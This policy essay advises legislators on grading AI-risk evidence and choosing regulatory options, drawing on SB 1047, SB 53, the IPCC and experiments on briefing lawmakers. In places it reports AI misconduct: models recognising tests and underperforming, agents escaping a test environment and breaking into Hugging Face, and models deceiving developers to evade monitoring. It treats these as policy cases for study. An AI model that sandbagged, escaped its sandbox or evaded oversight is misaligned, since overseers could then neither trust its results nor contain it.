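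Panel members who disagree about a claim can still agree on how to grade the evidence for it. If half a panel thinks that AI systems will eventually escape human control and half thinks this is fantasy, they can all sign a sentence such as "There is limited evidence and low agreement that this will happen, and we report it because the damage could be permanent." Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and ask authors to explain why they included them. When the IPCC planned its fifth assessment, one working-group chair wanted to exclude any result that rested on a single peer-reviewed paper. Authors objected, since one paper may be all that exists about a danger researchers have only just noticed.

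Reporting extreme possibilities can also invite accusations of exaggeration. According to E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, climate scientists had been open for years about the low probability of their highest-emissions scenario, yet conservative lawmakers often cited the scenario as proof that scientists exaggerate. An AI panel should expect the same and put the grade in the same sentence as the claim, so that anyone quoting the sentence would have to remove the grade deliberately.

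It isn't clear that AI panels err on the side of least drama, meaning that they understate harms. The UN panel notes that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted, but underestimating a skill is different from underestimating a harm. An AI panel with many members who work on catastrophic risk could also overstate harms.

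### A range, a dissent or a poll

Suppose a committee asks ten experts for the chance that a model will substantially help a novice with a biological weapon within three years. Five say 2% and five say 40%. The range "2% to 40%" is accurate, but readers will assume the estimates are spread evenly across it. The average, 21%, is worse, because none of the experts gave an estimate close to it.

A published dissent gives the reasons behind a disagreement. According to Bommasani, the IPCC reaches consensus through repeated discussion rather than voting, and its reports can describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments. At Asilomar, a single signed objection was followed by stricter proposals within a day. Readers may be unable to tell whether a dissent represents one eccentric or a large minority, so a panel should say how many members hold each view.

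A poll shows how opinion is distributed and can reveal what people disagree about. The UN panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and forecasters. The median forecast for annual growth in US productivity was about 1.2% for 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was between people who assumed the same AI progress. More research on AI capabilities would therefore do little to settle the disagreement, but research on how firms and workers adapt might.

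Poll results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group gave a median 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. A different group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely by that route than by all routes combined. The researchers know their field, but their answers evidently didn't come from well-formed estimates.

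For most questions, a panel can combine the methods. Members write down their estimates privately, discuss them, and write them down again. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend the private first round because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The report then gives the agreed grade, a chart of the individual estimates and a paragraph from each camp.

### Probabilities of events that have never happened

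In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no reliable way to estimate these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can calculate the chance of a component failing from physical theory. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases and no accepted theory, so experts' figures are personal opinions that look like measurements. A good record at forecasting elections doesn't show skill at predicting something so rare.

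Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, specialists put the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%, and long discussion did little to narrow the gap.

The usual reply is that legislators can't avoid making a judgment. A legislature that does nothing is acting as if the danger were improbable or the precautions too expensive, and a number at least lets other people examine that judgment. The estimates may also be precise enough for the decision. By the rule in Douglas's argument about false alarms, if a missed danger is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions that work are worth taking when the probability of danger is above 0.1%. Both groups' estimates are well above that, so their eightfold disagreement doesn't change the advice. If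 a missed danger is only 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the two groups would give opposite advice.

This reply justifies only modest precautions. If extinction counts as a billion times worse than a false alarm, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any rule, so the calculation can't separate good policies from bad ones. Even the IPCC's better-grounded figures are hard to interpret. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that the IPCC mixes statistics that treat probability as long-run frequency with statistics that treat it as degree of belief. He suggests that its likelihoods express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis.

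On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a panel shouldn't publish a single official probability of AI catastrophe. It can publish members' individual estimates, labelled as opinions. It will learn more by asking the same members questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether a model will pass a particular safety test. Legislators could then see whose forecasts had been accurate, although forecasting a test correctly is only modest evidence that someone can forecast a catastrophe.

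### How the two AI reports word their findings

Bengio and colleagues mostly describe the state of knowledge in plain words. They write, for example, that early evidence shows no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for young workers in certain jobs. They also separate the well-supported risks from the rest, which comes close to grading the evidence. But their executive summary uses "likely" without a probability range, for instance when it says AI will likely automate many cognitive tasks, so readers have to supply the number themselves, as Budescu's volunteers did.

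The UN panel's wording is looser. The panel writes in its summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and "may" could cover any probability from one in a million to nine in ten. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), Bengio said at the report's launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Science can't guarantee that the next airliner will land safely either, so legislators need to know how far AI falls short of the assurance they expect from aircraft.

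The report's summary goes further than its evidence on chatbots and suicide. It links chatbots that flatter their users to "documented deaths", while a later passage describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to self-harm and suicide. The deaths are facts, but the extent to which chatbots caused them needs a separate grade.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does better with its forecast about AI agents, which states its condition, "If this rate of improvement continues". The panel also discloses that its members broadly agree and that no member has to endorse every point. It doesn't identify the points in dispute, although documenting disagreement is part of its mandate. Its next annual report, which it expects to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, would be a good opportunity to adopt a scale and to count the members on each side of the main disputes.

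### Grading one claim from start to finish

Suppose a draft briefing says:

> "AI is making cyberattacks far more dangerous."

The sentence combines a claim about what models can do with a claim about how much harm results. It gives no date, and "far more dangerous" could mean more attacks, costlier attacks or harder ones to stop. The drafter starts with the part that researchers have measured:

> "AI models can find serious flaws in widely used software."

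Several kinds of evidence support this. CyberGym scores rose steeply in a year. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the flaws in real software. The UN panel reports that a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The drafter discounts some of this evidence because developers have an interest in showing off their models, and the number of fixes partly depends on how hard people are looking. But independent programmers can inspect a repaired flaw, and the sources all support the same conclusion. The drafter rates the evidence as robust and the agreement as high, which justifies high confidence.

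The evidence about harm is much thinner. Companies' security teams have found criminals and state-associated groups using AI, which shows that it happens but not how much damage it adds. The same skill also helps defenders repair software before anyone attacks it. Since the drafter can't tell which effect is larger, the guidance calls for no confidence level and no probability, only the ratings for evidence and agreement. The finished sentence reads:

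> "By July 2026, AI models had become much better at finding serious flaws in widely used software (high confidence), but researchers could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from this (limited evidence, low agreement)."

A note underneath lists the sources, the reasons for the markdowns, and the evidence that would change the grade, such as reliable figures on the cost of attacks before and after the new models appeared. Because the sentence is dated July, an aide who wanted to reuse it in December would first have to add the attacks reported since then and regrade the second half.

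## Writing options before harm is proven

A committee may have a carefully graded finding, such as the one about AI and software flaws, and still not know what to do with it. Members could wait for better evidence, restrict the models now, or legally require companies to produce the missing evidence.

### How much proof a law needs

In August 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom to oppose SB 1047, which would have been the country's first AI safety law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, writing that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

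That autumn, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* made the same argument more carefully. Its 17 authors, several of whom had company ties that the article did not list, wrote that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They asked for more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technology. For example, a law aimed at chatbots will prevent little if a novice can find the same weapon instructions with a search engine.

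In the main reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the existing evidence is slanted, so demanding proof means neglecting some dangers more than others. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. For example, they can train a model to stop making openly prejudiced remarks while subtler prejudices in its choice of words persist.

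Rare disasters leave little evidence until they happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. The example proves less than they suggest, because people had warnings before the tenth launch and did not act on them. More evidence would not have helped unless someone had been willing to act on it.

Their most useful contribution is the distinction between substantive and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may build or release, and a process rule governs how they work and what they document. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, because the legislature might ban something harmless. But Casper and colleagues say that thin evidence is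 a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these can supply what is missing. A rule with that main purpose is an evidence-seeking policy. They list 15 objectives for such rules:

| Purpose | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | A government AI institute |
| Make developers write things down | Registration of frontier models; basic facts and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
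| Let others check the documents | Redacted copies for the public and full copies for the authorities; courts that can compare a developer's documents with its rivals' |
| Bring problems to light | Labels on AI-generated content; whistleblower protection; incident reports |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part. The United States had adopted only one, a government institute.

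The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article also called for a registry, testing and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no specific role in them. Rishi Bommasani, who led the article, was then a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report recommended several kinds of "evidence-generating policy". By mid-2025 hardly anyone in this debate opposed process rules in principle, but there was still disagreement about when a legislature may go further.

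### Testing both arguments

A "high standard" is a weak guide because nobody says how high it should be. Douglas's argument about false alarms implies that the answer depends on how bad each mistake would be. A cheap rule that a legislature can easily repeal needs less proof than an expensive rule that is hard to repeal, so one standard for all AI policy would be too strict for some rules and too lax for others.

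What counts as proof also matters. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Their better example is ExxonMobil, whose researchers' climate models projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. A legislator who accepted only observed damage as proof would have disregarded those projections.

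Casper and colleagues' argument about costs is weaker. They call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. That's probably right for one form, but they propose 15 objectives, nine of which require developers to document something. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to perform the heaviest duties, such as risk assessments. If so, the law would add less new information than the list suggests, and would mostly make the reports comparable and reach developers who haven't promised anything.

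Reporting requirements can also change behaviour for the worse. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a company that must report only when it carries out a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, the company does best by skipping it or doing it badly. If the report is due on the day of release, staff will rush it. Arnold and Llerena prefer reports at regular intervals, with required minimum contents.

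The incentives are arguably worse without a duty to document. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down a product's dangers, because an injured customer's lawyer may use the memo in court. Casper and colleagues argue that a duty to document takes away the option of staying silent. Companies could still write something bland, so the law also needs someone with the skill and authority to question what they have written.

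One of the 15 objectives is more a liability rule than a process rule. If a court can compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, a developer that does less than its rivals risks losing a lawsuit, which sets a minimum level of care. The objective may be a good idea, but a committee should debate it as a liability rule.

Industry's larger fear is that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. I think that is mostly right, but incident reports record only harms, not benefits such as helping a doctor reach a diagnosis. A legislature that collects only incident reports will see a distorted picture, so it should also ask how people use the models. Developers disclose very little about this. The 14 large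 developers scored in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index averaged 15% for publishing information on their models' effects after release.

Pressure for heavier rules grew after a cyberattack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, which California's reporting law did not cover. So far, that pressure hasn't come from paperwork. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, and members of Congress have since proposed stricter federal bills.

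Casper and colleagues are right that immature evidence is no reason to delay disclosure rules, as long as the rules specify the minimum developers must disclose and exempt small developers. The 2024 article is right that a legislature should have more evidence before it restricts a product, as long as the standard of evidence varies with what the restriction would cost.

### A ladder of options

An adviser can list the options from cheapest to most expensive and state what a legislator would have to believe to support each one.

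| Option | Cost to developers | How easily a legislature can undo it | What a legislator has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research and public testing laboratories | None | Easily, in the next budget | The question matters |
| Require disclosure and incident reports | Low for large companies | Easily, though published information stays public | Companies know things that legislators need |
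| Require outside testing | Moderate: staff time, access and some delay | Less easily, once testing firms depend on the business | The tests measure something relevant to the danger |
| Set a trigger for later action | Little until something sets it off | Easily beforehand, much less easily afterwards | A particular finding would justify the action |
| Restrict release, by a waiting period, licence or ban | High: lost sales and delayed benefits | With difficulty, because licensed companies may defend the system | The harm is probable and serious enough to outweigh the cost |

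A bill can use several of these together, and a legislature doesn't have to climb them in order.

Some options also require the bill to define its targets more precisely than others. The amount of computing power used in training is a poor measure of danger, but Casper and colleagues argue that a reporting rule can still use a threshold based on it, because the worst result is that a harmless company has to file a report. A ban based on the same threshold would keep harmless products off the market and miss dangerous ones.

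A more restrictive rule is sometimes easier to justify when it delays something that can't be undone. Nobody can recall published weights, so a short waiting period for open-weight models needs less proof than its place at the bottom of the table implies, while a permanent licensing system needs more.

Some safety rules leave the product as useful as before. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars in 1968, after the industry had fought the idea. Belts have since saved about 8,900 American lives a year without making cars less useful. When a company objects to a proposed AI rule, a legislator might first ask which useful things the model could no longer do under the rule.

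### Triggers

A trigger is an observable finding, fixed in advance, that starts a stated action or review. It lets members who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive agree on what to do if the danger does arrive, so even those who expect the trigger never to be met can vote for it.

AI companies already use their own triggers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security. OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model and chose the response itself, whereas a legislature would want someone else to do at least one of those jobs.

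A trigger in a bill has to say what the finding is, who makes it, what happens next and when the arrangement ends. For example:

> "If two independent evaluators report within twelve months of each other that a model broke into a defended test network without human help, the agency must publish the finding within 14 days, and the developer must not release the model more widely for 60 days. The agency must report to both chambers by day 30, and each chamber must vote by day 60 on whether to extend the delay. If no evaluator has reported such a finding by 1 January 2029, this section expires."

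The hardest part to write is the finding that triggers the bill's requirements. Some models can recognise a test and underperform, so a trigger that depends only on test scores might never go off. The bill can also use real events as triggers, such as the theft of a model's weights. The EU's AI Act handles a similar problem by presuming that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. It also lets the regulator consider other signs, such as how many businesses use the model.

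The strength of the action should match the reliability of the finding. An automatic response prevents opponents from stalling, but false alarms also trigger it. Publication and a short delay are minor enough to be automatic, but legislators should vote on a licensing system by a set deadline.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date requires someone to report by a set date on whether a law still makes sense, but the law stays in force if the legislature ignores the report. An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends the law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Under a review date, inaction favors the law's supporters, because opponents need a majority to change it. An expiry clause shifts the burden of winning a majority to the supporters.

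An expiry clause is therefore a good way to keep an early, clumsy rule from becoming entrenched. But a useful law can also expire because a committee chair never scheduled a vote to renew it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. Companies may also put off spending on compliance as the expiry date approaches.

Expiry clauses suit the most burdensome rules, which do the most damage if they are mistaken. Reporting rules need a review date instead, because incident reports become more valuable as they accumulate, and a gap in the series could hide the change legislators were looking for. US pesticide law combines both ideas to some extent, since regulators can register a product conditionally and must evaluate it again later.

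Lawmakers should set the review date by when evidence will be available. If companies file their first reports in a law's second year, there will be nothing to review that year. A review five years out would be too late because AI capabilities are doubling so quickly. One workable schedule is a short annual review of definitions and thresholds, with a full review in the third year. The governments that negotiated the ozone treaty wrote regular reviews into it from the beginning.

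### What a warning is worth

Simple arithmetic can show when a reporting rule is worth its cost. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose AI models have a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm over the next few years, and a licensing system would cost $1.5 billion and halve that chance. Licensing would prevent $1 billion of harm on average, which is less than it costs. It would be worth the cost only if the chance of harm were above 3%, because half of 3% of $100 billion is $1.5 billion.

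The legislature could instead require incident reports, at a cost of $0.05 billion. If the harm is on its way, the reports give a warning 60% of the time. If it isn't, they give a false alarm 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 possible futures, this is what would happen on average:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is coming | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harm isn't coming | 98 | 882 | 980 |
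| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Of every 110 warnings, 98 are false, but a warning still raises the chance of harm from 2% to about 11% (12 ÷ 110). That is well above 3%, so the legislature should introduce licensing after a warning. It should not do so without one, because the chance of harm then falls to about 0.9%.

Licensing in the 110 futures with a warning costs $165 billion and prevents half of the 12 disasters, which saves $600 billion. The net gain is $435 billion, or about $0.44 billion per future when averaged over all 1,000. Economists call this average gain the value of information. The reports cost $0.05 billion, which leaves an average net benefit of about $0.39 billion. The value comes entirely from a better decision about licensing, so a legislature that would never pass a licensing law, regardless of the reports, would gain nothing by paying for them.

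Timing matters just as much, because the legislature may pay for licensing even when a true warning arrives too late for licensing to help. Licensing and reports together cost $215 billion over the 1,000 futures, and each timely warning saves an average of $50 billion. The reporting rule therefore breaks even only if at least 4.3 of the 12 true warnings, or about 36%, arrive in time.

For a legislator who puts the chance of harm at 4%, licensing immediately saves $0.5 billion on average. Waiting for the reports saves more, about $0.97 billion, if all the warnings come in time. If fewer than about 61% of the true warnings do, licensing immediately is better. A legislator who thinks harm is more likely, or who trusts the reports less, can therefore reasonably reject disclosure alone.

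Nobody knows the real figures, so an adviser who presented $0.44 billion as an estimate would mislead the committee. The break-even points (3%, 36% and 61%) are still useful because members can judge whether the true figures are higher or lower. The calculation assumes that all harm comes from a single $100 billion disaster, so a reporting rule that also helped companies prevent smaller accidents would be worth more.

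### How California's advice became SB 53

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined almost every option on the ladder. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says it would have required safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have created a state board to write further rules. Penalties would have started at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

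Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public false confidence. He wanted rules informed by an analysis of where the technology was going, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The working group Newsom then appointed published its final report in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it recommended drawing on companies' knowledge of their own models and having outsiders check what they say. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53. On 9 July, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding it along the lines the group had recommended. The Legislature narrowed the new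 version in September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th.

| What the report advised | What SB 53 requires | What legislators cut or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish more about safety practices | Developers with revenue above $500 million publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments | Any standard that the framework must meet; public reports on models used only inside the company |
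| Have third parties assess risks, and protect independent researchers | Large developers state how far outside evaluators took part | Yearly audits; legal protection for researchers |
| Protect whistleblowers | Companies may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Protection for contractors |
| Combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives; the public may also report | Most incidents that haven't yet hurt anybody |
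| Keep thresholds easy to update | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year | The attorney general's power to adjust who is covered |

The audits came closest to surviving. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added them to follow the working group's advice, with a start date of 2030 so that enough auditing firms could develop. By September the audits were gone, and the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

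These cuts made the law cheaper and easier to pass, and some are easy to defend. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million spared smaller companies, which the report aimed to protect. The law also requires developers to describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years, which gives outsiders something like the redaction log that METR published voluntarily. Dropping the attorney general's power to update the definitions was a worse choice, because any change to them now needs another bill.

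### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had attacked another company during an internal test of their hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena describe how the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for information that would help them with the test. About 700 agents took part. Two years earlier, many legislators had called this kind of loss of control hypothetical.

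OpenAI apparently didn't have to report the incident to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm to have already occurred: theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, loss of control that leads to injury or death, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

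The remaining kind needs no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack might meet the conditions about deception and testing, but that the one about catastrophe would be the hardest to satisfy. They also object that an official often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or what its behaviour implies about the risk of future disasters, until the company has explained what happened, and the law requires that explanation only if the conditions are met.

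An earlier version of the bill might well have covered the attack. Senator Scott Wiener's summary listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report. The September amendments limited certain categories to incidents that cause actual harm. In terms of the invented example, that change made nearly every warning late. A rule that requires reports only after harm occurs can help prevent another disaster, but it gives little warning of the first.

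Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress, so he isn't a neutral judge, and no one can know how the state board would have used its powers. His case for compulsory auditors is more convincing. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the attack only because OpenAI let them in. They agreed to examine just 18 days and not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or response had been adequate. Zoe Lofgren, one of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said she had no regrets.

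Little else is known about how the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing yearly summaries of anonymized, combined incident reports in January 2027, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations on definitions are due by the same month. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Both copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so they have the same gap.

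The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over technical mandates and for building rules around demonstrated risks. This is a fair defence of choosing process rules. But the state learned of the Hugging Face attack, a demonstrated risk, from the companies' public statements.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is more sympathetic. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and says that California still has to get enough information about serious incidents, build up its capacity for outside testing and prepare for AI that does AI research by itself. One of its 13 authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group and, as the report discloses, has since joined Anthropic.

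OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now wants it strengthened (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Arnold and Llerena propose a way to do this without much extra burden. Companies would report a wider range of events, including unexpected dangerous abilities and security failures, but most reports could be short and come at regular intervals. In an emergency, a company would send a brief notice and supply the details once the problem was under control. An agency could adjust the list of reportable events and investigate. At the very least, they say, a company should have to report a stolen model or a loss of control before anyone gets hurt.

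## Delivering the advice to legislators

Even carefully prepared options cannot inform a bill if they reach the wrong person or arrive too late. Researchers have run experiments on ways to deliver advice, several with sitting legislators. None of these experiments dealt with AI, and most measured outcomes other than votes.

### A randomised trial in Congress

In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran the most important experiment, described in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to join a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or to be offered only publicly available research materials. The subject was policy on children and families.

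In the programme, a trained associate first asked each office what it was working on and what it needed to know. The organisers then matched the office with researchers who knew that subject, taught them how Congress works, and arranged a meeting. According to Crowley and Scott (2023), the team then set goals and a timeline and named someone to follow up. Offices could later request fact sheets, briefings, testimony or comments on draft text. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices in an earlier pilot made 79 such requests.

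Over six months, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained language about research evidence. The share of offices that introduced at least one bill with such language was 23% higher in the programme than in the comparison group. The groups had not differed in the six months before. Staff in the programme also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding an issue, but no more valuable for settling a policy or defending a position.

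A bill could count as using research just by calling for a new study, and the trial didn't examine whether the bills were any better or became law. The team was also testing its own programme. But the offices were assigned at random, so the results can't be put down to offices that like research seeking out researchers. The trial is good evidence that personal help changes what offices write, though it is much weaker evidence that it changes the law.

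### The same briefing from two people

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether it matters who gives the advice. In 2016 a citizen advocate and a legislative staffer briefed different members of a southern state legislature, chosen at random, on bills to help veterans. Both gave the same information face to face. Members who were not briefed backed a bill publicly 16.3% of the time, compared with 13.5% for those assigned to the advocate and 26.7% for those assigned to the staffer. The staffer happened to be given more popular bills, and after adjusting for that, the researchers found that the staffer's briefings raised public support by about four percentage points. The advocate's briefings had no clear effect.

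The experiment had one person in each role, so it can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the individual. The staffer also appears to have been Adam Zelizer, one of the researchers, who described his work in the same legislature in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). He had joined the legislature's veterans' caucus as an unpaid intern and offered members a page on each bill and a briefing of about 15 minutes. Roughly one extra member signed on for every 20 he briefed.

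Zelizer also found that briefing a member made that member's officemates more likely to support the bill, with an effect about 60% as large as the effect on the member briefed. He thinks the information spread through their assistants, who shared a room. In Congress, the political scientist Christian Fong found that when a member joined a committee in mid-session, the member's usual allies voted with him or her about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. An adviser with little time should therefore probably brief the committee member whom others copy, and that member's aide. Zelizer warns that the effect may be much smaller on contested issues, and some AI bills are contested.

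### What officials read and what sways them

Emails reach more people but have less effect. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes an effort during the pandemic in which researchers, under their own names, emailed one- or two-page fact sheets to 3,034 state legislators. Over about a year, these legislators posted 24% more messages about COVID-19 that used research language than a control group did. Each mailing led to about two useful exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify, which is very few for a list that long.

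Legislators' stated preferences don't always predict which emails they open. In earlier surveys, Republican state legislators were especially keen on economic evidence. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested emails about child maltreatment on 6,509 legislators. Including the cost of maltreatment to the legislator's own state increased the number of Democrats who opened the email, but not the number of Republicans. It didn't lead more legislators in either party to click through to the brief.

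When officials do read the evidence, they respond much more to the size of an effect than to how it was measured. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local officials pairs of invented programmes and asked which they would recommend. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Testing a programme in a randomised experiment rather than a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could have been chance. Officials also rated a study as more rigorous when its result was bigger. Only 2.5% of them held elected office, and fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, so legislators may respond differently.

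Wording also mattered. Programmes with large effects gained more than ten points when the researchers expressed the result as a percentage change instead of in percentage points. AI models' scores on the CyberGym hacking test rose from 22.6% to 83.1%, an increase of 268%. An adviser who gives only the 268% figure will probably alarm more people than one who gives the two scores, which let readers judge for themselves.

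### What members and staff say they need

Interviews and surveys explain some of the results, though they are weaker evidence than experiments because people may misjudge their own habits. *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017) draws on surveys and interviews of 157 members and staff. When asked what decides whether someone uses a piece of research, they put credibility first and relevance second. They mostly judged credibility by the source's name or a colleague's recommendation, and rarely distinguished between kinds of research.

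None of the 11 MPs who answered the question said they had enough time to find and use research. A member of the House of Lords said that someone could propose an amendment the night before a debate, and that few academics could produce an answer by morning. Respondents wanted short, plainly written papers with a summary at the top, though one peer warned that summaries can be too short to be useful.

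Advice had more influence at the start of an inquiry, when it could still shape the questions. One MP thought the most important meeting was the one at which members tell the clerks what the report should cover. Missing it meant waiting until the clerks had written a draft. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) similarly reports that American state legislators say research is easiest to introduce through a committee and harder to introduce later in the process, when time is short.

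Legislators don't seem to mind being approached. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* quotes one who said, "It would be great if academics contacted us more," and who would otherwise rely on lobbyists for bill ideas. But when the 25 health committee leaders interviewed for *State legislators' sources and use of information* were asked whom they trusted most, they named advocacy, lobby and industry groups as well as government sources.

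### Two parties, two reading lists

One party's staff may never have seen the studies in an adviser's brief, even if the brief is otherwise sound. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) found that the two sides share only about 5% of their scientific sources, based on the papers cited in about 49,000 congressional committee documents and 191,000 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology.

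That figure exaggerates the divide, because a paper with only one citation can't be cited by both sides. So the researchers shuffled the party labels at random and found that both sides would have cited 12–13% of papers by chance. The actual share was less than half that. Among papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, both sides cited 31%, compared with the 59% expected by chance.

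The two sides cite different studies even when they write about the same policy. The left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute each published a paper on the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 studies, but only one appeared in both papers. The Urban Institute cited several studies of how the gains and losses are distributed, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost nothing but studies of jobs and labour supply.

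Trust also differs by party. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional aides, officials, lobbyists and others in politics, 61% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans rated the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy. An Academies report may therefore settle a question for a committee's Democrats but not for its Republicans.

Furnas and Wang (2026) found in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* that the papers both sides cite were older, more prominent among scientists and less likely to be preprints. In computer science, the overlap was only 20–25% of what chance would produce, compared with about half in economics. The data end before Congress's current debates about AI, and computer science covers far more than AI safety, but the pattern is discouraging for a field that relies on recent preprints.

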